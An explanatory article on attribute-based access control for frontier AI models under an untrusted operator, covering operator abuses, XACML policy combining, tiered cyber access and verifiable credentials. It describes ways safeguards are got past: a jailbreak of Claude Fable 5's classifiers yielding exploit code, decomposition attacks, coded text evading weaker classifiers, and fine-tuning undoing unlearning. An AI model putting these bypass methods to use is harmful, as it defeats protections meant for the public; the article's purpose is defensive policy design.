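# Attribute-based access control for frontier AI models when the operator is not trusted

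## Who controls access to a frontier model, and what it means not to trust the operator

In computer security, access control determines who may do what with a protected resource, such as a file or a database. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants or refuses each request by checking a rule against facts, called attributes, about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. In 2011 the council of US federal chief information officers recommended ABAC for sharing information between organisations (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014, *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*).

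The resource here is a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Most users never have a copy and instead send requests over a network to an operator, the company that operates the machines that run the model. The operator ordinarily also applies the access rules, and everyone else has to trust that it does.

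### The parties

The developer trains the model and is the first to hold its weights. It may run the model itself or leave that to a cloud company, which rents out data centres, or to a customer with suitable machines. Most customers, though, only send requests to the model and pay for the answers. An auditor is an outside party, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, that tests or inspects the model. A regulator sets legal limits on who may use the model and for what. An issuer vouches for an attribute, such as a laboratory's biosafety accreditation, by signing a statement called a credential.

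One company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells them through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, under two arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and processes the data outside AWS's boundary, while on Amazon Bedrock, AWS processes the data within its own infrastructure. So either company can be the operator of the same model, depending on which service the customer picked. Even where Anthropic runs the model, AWS supplies the sign-in and access control, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, and audit logging goes through an AWS service.

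Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic and also supplies it with data centres and chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing called Amazon, Google and Microsoft "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warned that they could favour their own AI models. Sales through the three companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The company enforcing an access rule may therefore have a commercial interest in the outcome, though none of this is evidence of misconduct.

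### The actions

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access to a model into which group gets access, which part of the model it gets access to, and what it may do with that part. Four actions need their own rules.

Querying means sending the model an input and receiving its output. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which changes its behaviour. A customer can do this through the operator's service without seeing the weights. Inspecting means looking at the model's internals, such as the weights or the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Copying the weights means taking away a readable copy.

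Copying a model differs from the other actions because the holder of a copy can query, fine-tune and inspect it without permission, and later policy changes don't affect that copy. Kembery and colleagues note that once developers release a model for download, people can share it worldwide and nobody can retract it. They also warn that tight restrictions can delay safety research, which needs substantial access, or concentrate power in a few companies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats access and security as separate needs that can conflict. A workable policy therefore has to allow some parties to take some actions.

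### Lists, roles and attributes

The oldest common method for networked systems is the access-control list, which records who may use each protected object and what each person may do. The owner decides whom to add before any request arrives, by checking each person's identity and circumstances. Hu and colleagues criticize this arrangement because the decision stays fixed while circumstances change. If an evaluator's contract ends and nobody removes the name, the evaluator still has access, and over the years people accumulate privileges that they should have lost.

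Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and people to those roles. An administrator might define a role called "safety tester", let that role query unreleased models, and assign staff to it. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes only that person's role assignment. The method works less well when a decision depends on several facts. If access requires recent training, a particular site and a particular project, the administrator needs a separate role for each combination, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

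ABAC drops the fixed assignments and evaluates a rule when a request comes in. The decision is a function *f(s, o, a, e)* that returns permit or deny, where *s* stands for the attributes of the requester (the "subject"), *o* for those of the object, *a* for the action and *e* for conditions such as the date. A rule for a frontier model might permit inspection if the requester is currently accredited as an evaluator, the accreditation covers the model's risk tier, and the date falls within the testing period. Lists and roles are in effect special cases, since a list tests only the attribute "identity" and a role system only the attribute "role". The main gain is that the owner can write a rule that covers people it has never heard of, so a newly accredited evaluator qualifies without anybody editing a list.

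That flexibility makes it harder to tell who has access. A list shows this directly, but Hu and colleagues warn that finding out who could reach a given object under ABAC may mean simulating a request from every known user. ABAC also depends on more parties than a list, where the owner checks people and admits them. It relies as well on the bodies that assign the attributes and those that write the rules, and an error by any of them can let the wrong person in.

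Two components carry out the policy. The enforcement point sits between the requester and the model, and lets each request through or stops it. The decision point evaluates the rule. Suppose a university laboratory asks to fine-tune a model. The enforcement point holds the request and sends a description of it to the decision point. The decision point collects the laboratory's attributes and the model's, applies the rule and returns "permit" or "deny", which the enforcement point then carries out.

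The decision point and the enforcement point can sit on different machines and belong to different organisations. If a regulator ran the decision point, the operator couldn't misapply the rule but could still ignore the result. As long as the enforcement point runs on the operator's machines and readable weights lie behind it, the operator can receive a "deny" and serve the request anyway. Hu and colleagues wrote for organisations that install these mechanisms to protect their own objects, and so control the enforcement point themselves. Those who set the rules for a frontier model in somebody else's data centre don't have that control.

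### Six things a dishonest operator could do

Calling the operator untrusted is a design assumption, not an accusation. Under this assumption, a rule counts as enforced only if it would hold against an operator that wanted to break it. There are six ways to break a rule, numbered below for later reference.

1. Refuse a permitted request. The operator turns away an auditor or customer who satisfies the policy, or slows the service until it is useless.
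2. Allow a forbidden request. The operator serves someone whom the policy excludes, or permits an action that it rules out, such as fine-tuning by a customer cleared only for queries.
3. Run a different model from the one promised. The operator answers from a cheaper, older or altered model under the advertised name.
4. Read confidential prompts or test data. The operator looks at what customers send, or at the questions by which an auditor means to test the model.
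5. Copy the weights. The operator keeps a readable second copy outside the system that applies the policy.
6. Falsify the logs. The operator deletes, alters or invents entries in the record of who did what.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) applies the three traditional aims of computer security, confidentiality, integrity and availability, to AI systems. Abuses 4 and 5 break confidentiality, and abuse 1 breaks availability. Abuses 2, 3 and 6 break integrity, because the system does something other than what it should or misreports what it did. Customers mainly have to worry about abuses 1, 3 and 4. Developers whose models run in another company's data centre mainly have to worry about abuse 5, and regulators about abuses 2 and 6.

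Abuse 3 is the best documented, because outsiders can test for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the motives. A smaller model, or a version of the same model with its numbers stored less precisely, costs less to run, and an operator under heavy load may reroute requests without intending to deceive. Having more intermediaries makes the problem worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that put competing vendors' models behind one network address, so the customer can no longer confirm that the model requested is the one that answers.

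*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the least regulated part of this market, "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 model offerings tested at three of the services, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, and the resold versions about 37%. The researchers caution that such evidence is probabilistic and does not establish intent. The same services illustrate abuse 2, since they sell in regions where the developers forbid access. A reseller need not run any model itself, but one that secretly answers from its own cheaper model becomes an operator without its customers being able to tell.

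In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies tested a way for customers to detect a more careful dishonest operator, one that swaps models for only some requests. The method needs 200 ordinary requests and less than 16 US cents in fees. The auditor runs its own copy of the promised model and measures how improbable each returned answer is under that copy. Each answer gets a score *z = S/√V*, where *S* is how much more surprising the answer's words are, in total, than the model's own typical choices, and *V* is the expected variance of that total. Honest operators use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

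Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When 10% of the answers came from the main substitute model, the method detected the swap in 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of trials, depending on the model and the type of request. In one case it detected no swaps at that rate, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. A more basic limit is that the auditor needs the weights of the promised model, which customers of a closed frontier model don't have. Cai and colleagues add that an operator can learn to recognise audit questions and use the genuine model only for those.

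Customers rely on the operator's promises for protection against abuse 4. AWS, for example, states that it processes customer data on Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic or any third party. Customers have no ordinary means of checking such a statement, and Allen and colleagues note that an operator could in principle sell users' names and medical conditions to advertisers or insurers. They also observe that privacy depends on integrity, because an encrypted connection is little help if the program receiving the prompts forwards them all to an insurer. Abuse 3 can therefore lead to abuse 4, and abuse 4 can also enable abuse 3, because an operator that has read an auditor's test questions knows which requests to answer honestly.

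The remaining abuses are harder to detect or prove. A requester notices a refusal, but the operator can claim that the request never arrived or did not satisfy the policy. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Because the operator usually writes the logs, abuse 6 can hide abuses 2 and 5.

### Curious, cheating, coerced and compromised operators

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy party. An "honest but curious" party follows the agreed procedure correctly but studies and keeps whatever it sees. Such an operator commits abuse 4, and abuse 5 if the procedure ever exposes readable weights to it, but it runs the right model and applies the right rule. A cheating operator, which cryptographers call "malicious", departs from the procedure whenever doing so benefits it, and can commit all six abuses. A safeguard that hides data from a curious operator may fail against one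 that feeds it false inputs or runs altered software, and protection against active cheating generally takes more resources.

A company with good intentions can end up behaving like either kind. Under coercion, a government or a criminal group forces it to hand over the weights, serve an excluded party or cut off a permitted one, and may forbid it to say so. In an insider compromise, an employee with administrator rights does the same without the company's knowledge, on their own account or for someone else. An outside attacker who steals that employee's login can do so too. A good reputation or a strict contract helps little here, because the danger comes from how much any one person or organisation is able to do, not from the company's intentions. A company may therefore want limits on its own powers, since it can't surrender a key that it doesn't hold.

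### Encryption, signatures and hashes

Nearly every attempt to restrict an operator uses three standard tools. The first, encryption, scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest form, the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles the data. In public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Encryption protects data in storage and as it crosses a network. But an ordinary machine must decrypt data before computing with it, so an operator that runs an encrypted model on ordinary hardware has readable weights in its memory. Avoiding this requires special methods, such as enclaves, which are hardware-isolated environments designed to shut out the machine's own operator.

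A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. A signature does not show that the message is true, so an operator that signs its own logs can sign false ones.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. Hu and colleagues describe hashing each attribute of an object and signing the collection of hashes, so that a checker can detect later tampering and identify which attribute changed. A developer could likewise publish a signed hash of a model's weights, and an auditor who received the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the right one. A customer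 who receives only the model's answers has no file to hash, and so cannot use the published hash to check which weights produced them.

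## Writing an access policy for queries, fine-tuning, inspection and weights

Most access policies begin as sentences in ordinary language, such as "accredited auditors may inspect high-risk models". In their guide for the US standards agency NIST, Hu and colleagues warn that such sentences can be ambiguous and hard to translate into rules a machine can apply. The auditor sentence doesn't specify whose accreditation counts, whether an expired one will do, or what "inspect" includes. A machine-readable version has to refer to attributes with definite values, which Hu and colleagues treat as name-value pairs, such as "accreditation tier = 3".

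A policy must make the decision function *f(s, o, a, e)* return either permit or deny for every combination of requester, object, action and circumstances. In practice, people write a policy as separate rules rather than a single formula, and a developer's security staff, its lawyers and a regulator may each contribute some. When these rules conflict, the decision point must still return one answer.

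### How rules combine

The standards body OASIS maintains XACML, a language for writing such rules. In February 2026 it published drafts that split the language in two. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) defines how to evaluate a policy in any file format. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) now covers only how to write one in XML, a text format for structured data.

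In both, a rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and a condition on the attributes. If the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If it is false, the rule returns "NotApplicable" and does not affect the outcome. If the decision point cannot evaluate the condition, for instance because a database is down, the rule returns "Indeterminate".

A combining algorithm turns the results of all the rules into one. Suppose one rule lets paying customers fine-tune a model, another bars customers under investigation, and a paying customer under investigation asks to fine-tune. "Deny-overrides" returns Deny if any rule does, so the customer is refused. "Permit-overrides" returns Permit if any rule does, so the customer can fine-tune the model. Under "first-applicable", the decision point checks the rules in order and takes the first result other than NotApplicable, so the answer depends on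 which rule comes first.

When a rule fails with an error, OASIS labels the error with the answer the rule could have given, writing Indeterminate{D} if it could only have denied and Indeterminate{P} if it could only have permitted. Under deny-overrides, if one rule returns Permit and another permitting rule fails, the result is still Permit, because the failed rule could not have changed it. If a denying rule fails instead, the combined result is Indeterminate, because that rule might have produced a Deny.

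An enforcement point can't act on "Indeterminate", though. For the top level of a policy, OASIS suggests "deny-unless-permit", which returns Permit if any component does and Deny in every other case. Used alone, it lets one Permit outweigh any number of Denies. A policy writer can avoid this by putting a deny-overrides policy inside a deny-unless-permit one, so that the inner policy puts prohibitions first and the outer policy turns errors into refusals. OASIS also cautions against treating NotApplicable as permission, as many web servers do, because a request whose spelling doesn't quite match a rule would then be allowed.

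### Missing attributes and obligations

In the 2026 draft, a missing attribute counts by default as an empty collection of values. This is harmless in a rule that permits access, since a requester without an accreditation doesn't satisfy a rule that requires one, but it can be dangerous in a rule that denies access. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If a person is a credit risk but that fact never reaches the decision point, they get in. The fact may be missing because the server that holds it has failed, because somebody took the server down, or because privacy controls let the person withhold it.

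The policy writer can mark an attribute as required, so that its absence produces Indeterminate instead of an empty collection. More broadly, OASIS advises avoiding "everyone except" rules where possible. Such rules also fail when circumstances change. For example, if a department that bars secretaries from altering its software merges with one that calls them administrative assistants, the rule won't cover the administrative assistants.

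If a request is refused because attributes are missing, the decision point may tell the enforcement point which ones, so that the requester can supply them and try again. OASIS makes this optional because an attacker could use the same information to learn which attributes to obtain or forge.

Some permissions come with duties, which the standard calls obligations. In one OASIS example, a physician may write to a patient's record provided the patient gets an email about it. For a frontier model, typical obligations would be to log a request or to delete a customer's data after use. The enforcement point must refuse access unless it understands every obligation and can and will carry it out. The draft defines no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's operator have to agree on what each one means.

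An enforcement point can write a log entry before it releases an answer, but it can only commit to deletion, which comes later. An operator that accepts the obligation to delete and then ignores it gets the same Permit as an honest one. OASIS acknowledges that the whole system depends on the enforcement point enforcing decisions, and leaves how the parties come to trust each other outside the specification.

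### A worked policy for one model

This example uses an imaginary model M in risk tier 3 and four requesters. A public user has only an account. A security researcher holds a credential from an industry body. A customer holds the developer's licence to fine-tune M. An auditor holds a government institute's accreditation for models up to tier 3. A shared register records whether each account is in good standing or suspended. An automated classifier labels each answer "general", "dual-use cyber" or "prohibited". Dual-use material has both harmless and harmful uses.

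```
POLICY model_M                    combine by deny-unless-permit
  ON DENY: log the refusal

  POLICY rules_for_M              combine by deny-overrides

    RULE 1  PERMIT query
      IF   output.category = general

    RULE 2  PERMIT query
      IF   output.category = dual_use_cyber
      AND  requester.credential = security_researcher
      AND  credential.expiry >= today
      OBLIGATION: log request and answer; delete both after 90 days

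    RULE 3  PERMIT fine_tune
      IF   requester.licence = fine_tune_M
      AND  licence.expiry >= today
      AND  dataset.screening = passed
      OBLIGATION: log the dataset's hash; delete the dataset after training

    RULE 4  PERMIT query, inspect
      IF   requester.accreditation_tier >= model.tier
      AND  accreditation.expiry >= today
      AND  today is within test_period
      OBLIGATION: log the session; delete saved data after test_period

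    RULE 5  DENY every action
      IF   requester.standing = suspended        (attribute required)

    RULE 6  DENY copy_weights
```

A missing attribute makes the condition false unless a rule marks that attribute as required. The table gives the results of six requests, all from accounts in good standing.

| Request | Rules that matter | Inner result | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user asks how to install a security update | 1 permits | Permit | Permit |
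| Public user asks for code that exploits a software flaw | none applies | NotApplicable | Deny |
| Security researcher asks for the same code | 2 permits | Permit | Permit, with logging and deletion |
| Customer submits a screened dataset for fine-tuning | 3 permits | Permit | Permit, with logging and deletion |
| Customer asks for a copy of the weights | 6 denies | Deny | Deny |
| Auditor asks to inspect M while the register is offline | 4 permits, 5 fails | Indeterminate | Deny |

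No rule applies to the public user's request for exploit code, so the outer policy turns NotApplicable into Deny. The researcher gets an answer to the same request because of one additional attribute. Only the auditor can get "prohibited" answers, because rule 4 ignores the category. A safety test may need to check whether the model can produce them.

No rule permits copying, but rule 6 explicitly forbids it to guard against later additions. If the sales department adds a rule that lets large customers download M, deny-overrides still blocks the download until somebody deliberately removes rule 6.

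The auditor is refused even though rule 4 returns Permit. Rule 5 returns Indeterminate{D} because the auditor's standing is unavailable. Deny-overrides combines the two results into Indeterminate, which deny-unless-permit turns into Deny. If the writer had not marked the attribute as required, rule 5 would have returned NotApplicable and the auditor would have been given access. A suspended auditor who found a way to block the register's response would also have been given access.

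While the register is down, rule 5 also blocks the public user's question about security updates, so a policy writer might require the check only for fine-tuning, inspection and sensitive queries. The rule also gives a dishonest operator a way to commit abuse 1, the refusal of a permitted request. The operator can keep an auditor out by cutting its own connection to the register, because the policy then prescribes a Deny.

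### From text queries to possession of the weights

A policy should grant each of the four actions separately, because only possession of the weights includes all the others. A customer can fine-tune M without seeing its internals. An auditor can inspect those internals without changing the model, so rule 4 gives the auditor no right to fine-tune.

Text-only querying leaves the operator with the most control, because the operator can check each answer before releasing it and can revoke the requester's access from the next question on.

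Permission to fine-tune affects every later query to the altered model. The policy therefore has to check the training examples beforehand and then treat the result as a new object with its own risk tier, whether or not it inherits M's restrictions. Fine-tuning can also undo limits on what the model will reveal. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied an "unlearning" method, meant to remove specialist knowledge after training, to a model with 800 million parameters. Further training on 512 passages from the removed subject mostly reversed the effect.

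Inspection usually means reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. An operator can limit which prompts an auditor runs, which parts of the network the auditor sees and for how long. It can also end the session, but it can't take back what the auditor has already saved, so rule 4 requires deletion. The policy should treat reading activations and overwriting them as separate actions, because overwriting changes what the model does.

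### Why queries are the hard case

Ordinary access control protects objects that already exist. Hu and colleagues say an object receives its attributes from its creator or from an automated scanning tool. M's weights likewise had a risk tier before anyone requested them. With a query, the sensitive object is the answer, which doesn't exist when the request arrives. The access control system has to predict the answer's category from the question, or read the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway if the user isn't allowed to see it.

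The decision then depends on the classifier's statistical guess. If the classifier labels exploit code "general", rule 1 releases the code to everyone, even though the decision point applied the policy correctly. If the classifier labels ordinary debugging "dual-use cyber", the public user gets an unintended refusal.

Even a better classifier could not always tell from a request's content whether it is dangerous. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect could ask it in the same words. Wybitul argues that a system which looks only at content must therefore refuse some legitimate users or serve some dangerous ones. The system can try to infer the requester's purpose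 from the conversation, but the requester can lie.

The proposed remedy combines content categories with verified facts about the requester. Experts in a field divide its knowledge into categories by risk and decide what verification each requires. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces restricted material, the system checks whether the requester holds the right credential. If not, it refuses and states which verification would unlock the answer. When the classifier's result is uncertain, the system might generate the answer but log and review it before release.

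The case for requiring verification is strongest for questions that models already refuse. If a provider requires it only for those questions, verified users can get answers that were previously unavailable, and nobody loses existing access. This need not reduce safety if the verification is strict enough to deter most attackers. Restricting questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, because every legitimate user in the field would then have to get verified.

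### Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions

In a decomposition attack, an attacker breaks a forbidden question into a series of mundane technical ones and combines the answers. A function that judges one request at a time won't flag any of them. This is a serious objection to any policy of the kind worked out above, because the attack works even when every answer is classified correctly.

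Wybitul's reply is to restrict the pieces. If the system refuses questions in the grey zone by default, the attacker needs a credential for each piece, however the question is worded. The system doesn't have to recognise the overall plan, so this still works if the attacker spreads the questions over many conversations or accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by listing the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves.

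Wybitul estimates how many queries would be affected by a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens. Based on Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude, it would affect 0.85% of queries. An existing set of safety classifiers, by comparison, wrongly refused about 0.5%. Biologists would run into the restriction constantly, while most other people would never encounter it. The estimate doesn't apply to computer security, where sensitive requests resemble everyday programming.

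The reply fails when the pieces are too ordinary to restrict. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into concepts that are all essential for harmless work. The reply also fails if another operator answers the same questions without verification, or if the attacker has a genuine credential.

A policy can handle some of these cases by adding the requester's history to the circumstances *e*, such as the number of restricted topics a person has touched in a month. Logging obligations would supply the data. But the operator then has to link each person's requests over time, and Wybitul lists surveillance and information leaks among the risks of tying requests to real identities.

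### Building the categories into the model

Every version of this scheme needs a reliable way to recognise restricted material. Separate classifiers are the practical choice today, and developers can update them without changing the model. These classifiers are often much less capable than the model they monitor, to avoid delaying answers, and an attacker can exploit this, for instance by using coded text that the model can decode but the classifier can't. Training a separate model for each group of users, without the material that group may not access, would be more robust because the model couldn't reveal that material, but a provider might need dozens of models.

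Wybitul's third option puts the classifier inside the model. A small expert module would hold the specialist knowledge of one restricted field, and a learned gate would switch the module on whenever the model needed that knowledge. In an example from the first version of Wybitul's paper, a user asks about viral surface proteins, and the virology gate opens as the model starts to answer. A mechanism outside the model detects this, checks whether the user is authorised, and stops the answer if they are not. An attacker who kept the gate shut would also lose access to the module's knowledge. Wybitul presented the design as entirely theoretical, without experiments.

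Roland and colleagues have since tested part of the idea. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a network and uses gradient routing, a way of steering what the model learns from particular examples into particular parameters. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time. The output of a layer is

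*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* *E<sub>i</sub>*(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

where *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, the other *E<sub>i</sub>* are the modules, and each *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Four modules therefore give 16 possible combinations from one training run.

The main experiment compared an 800-million-parameter GRAM model with five separate models, each trained without some of the restricted material. The GRAM model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With modules switched off, it came close to the separate models in both what it retained and what it lost, and it took a fifth of the compute to train. It also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning about as well as the separate models did, though the tests used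 only a small amount of fine-tuning data.

The "compute ratio" measures a model's knowledge of a subject as the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict text on that subject equally well. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep. On one removed topic it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. Both scores on the removed topic are well above zero because general knowledge of language helps with predicting any text.

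GRAM did better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With half the training data unlabelled, it scored an average of 0.60 on the removed subjects (lower is better), against 0.85 for filtered models, which had absorbed the unlabelled examples as general knowledge. The separation between kept and removed subjects grew as the researchers scaled the model up to 5 billion parameters. They have not tested GRAM at frontier scale and don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken it. They expect it to work less well where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily.

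The GRAM experiments support Wybitul's claim that modules can isolate knowledge, but they don't test whether a gate can detect restricted requests, because GRAM has no learned gate. GRAM does suggest a policy in which the decision point checks a requester's credentials first and sets the values of *m<sub>i</sub>* accordingly, so it doesn't have to classify each answer in the subjects the modules cover. This offers little protection by itself against an untrusted operator. Roland and colleagues show that raising a module's weight from zero back to one restores the capability, and an operator that holds the complete model can do that for anyone.

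### Tiered access in use

Developers have already used simpler versions of these policies. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 roughly corresponds to rule 1 of the worked policy and Mythos 5 to rule 2, except that Anthropic decides in advance which organisations get Mythos 5.

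The line between the two depends heavily on classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the boundary still yields nothing dangerous. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. This adds an outcome between Permit and Deny, in which the requester gets an answer from a different object.

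Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that less capable models could do the same and that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Both models were offline for part of June because of a US order that restricted access by nationality, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

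OpenAI has opened its cyber tools to more people while asking them for more proof of who they are. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026. Individuals who passed automated identity checks met fewer refusals on security tasks, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Customers in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities, so these tiers differ from the others in model weights as well as safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that companies can apply on behalf of a whole team and existing members can move up by providing further evidence.

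Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model from Anthropic. A developer can examine 40 organisations individually and keep what amounts to an access-control list, but to admit thousands of individuals it needs general rules about attributes and depends much more on the checks that verify those attributes.

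*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had proposed such a scheme for cybersecurity a year earlier, with filters on dual-use requests for most users and exemptions for authorised researchers. It called for classifiers that are hard to trick, and for a system to identify trusted researchers and monitor how they use the exemption.

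## Proving who a requester is without relying on the operator's records

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

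If a policy treats a missing attribute as a reason to refuse, and the attribute is missing for every requester, it refuses everybody. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a provider knows little about an ordinary user. It has an email address, a network address and a sign-up form that doesn't ask about nationality, and a commercial VPN easily disguises the user's location. Anthropic had started checking some users' identity documents in April, but those checks would not have settled who was a citizen. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licences in most US states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get one.

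A passport would not always have been enough to prove eligibility either. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the export rules don't count lawful permanent US residents as foreign. A Canadian with permanent residence could therefore use the models, while a Canadian on a work visa could not, though both hold Canadian passports.

With some notice, Anthropic could have reopened the models first to people who proved their status with a US passport or a residence card, so R Street goes too far in calling compliance "completely impossible". But the order gave no notice, and Commerce threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The threat gave the company a strong reason to refuse access when someone's status was in doubt.

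On 26 June, Commerce granted the first exemption. A letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could check this access-control list, unlike the attribute it replaced. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

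A crude attribute, such as being a foreign employee, can serve a policy's purpose badly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls on Anthropic's foreign staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Lawyers also disputed whether the order was valid. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. But even a lawful order would have met the same practical obstacle, because a policy can work only as well as the available attributes allow.

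### A credential from issue to revocation

A requester can use a verifiable credential to prove that they are, for example, an accredited auditor or a permanent resident. This is a digital credential that an issuer signs and the holder keeps, usually in an app. Anyone can check the issuer's signature, and the operator can't forge it. If the operator kept its own database of these attributes instead, outsiders would have to trust the database, and the operator could change an entry whenever it liked.

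Before issuing a credential, the issuer has to verify the requester's attributes. For example, a government institute might examine an evaluator's staff and security before accrediting it. The institute then signs a statement that contains the attributes, an expiry date and the holder's public key. The holder keeps the matching private key on a phone or a small hardware device and uses it at each presentation to show that the credential is theirs, so someone who copies only the credential can't use it.

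Expiry handles slow changes, such as the lapse of an accreditation that the evaluator must renew every year. If the institute discovers fraud in the second month, it needs a way to revoke the credential early. The decision point can check each credential with the issuer as it comes in. This gives the credential's current status, but it reveals to the issuer where and when each holder uses the credential, and nobody can get access while the issuer's server is down.

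A status list avoids the first problem and eases the second. The issuer publishes a signed list with one bit per credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. The decision point downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which entry it looked up. A list for 100,000 credentials takes up only 12.5 kilobytes before compression. However, a decision point that fetches the list once a day may accept a revoked credential for up to a day. A dishonest operator could also keep using last month's list to admit somebody whose accreditation has ended.

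Alternatively, the issuer can make credentials that last only a day and renew them automatically. It then revokes a credential by declining to renew it, so nobody needs a revocation list. But if the issuer goes offline for two days, all its holders lose access.

### Proving an accreditation without giving a name

Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal some attributes of a credential and hide the rest, unlike a paper certificate, which shows everything on it to everyone who checks it. The Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) gives the example of a person who proves that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

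One common method uses the hashes and signatures introduced earlier. Suppose an auditor wants to inspect model M, which is in risk tier 3 in the worked policy. The auditor's credential has six attributes: name, employer, nationality, field, accreditation tier and expiry date.

1. When it issues the credential, the institute attaches a different long random number to each attribute and hashes each pair. It signs the list of six hashes together with the auditor's public key, and gives the auditor the signed list and the random numbers.
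2. The auditor asks to inspect M. The decision point replies with a challenge, which consists of a fresh random number and the operator's network address, and asks for the tier and the expiry date.
3. The auditor's app sends the signed list, the two requested attributes with their random numbers, and a signature on the challenge made with the auditor's private key.
4. The decision point checks the institute's signature and confirms that the institute is an issuer it accepts.
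5. It hashes "accreditation tier = 3" with the random number supplied and looks for the result among the six signed hashes. It does the same with the expiry date. A match shows that the institute vouched for those values.
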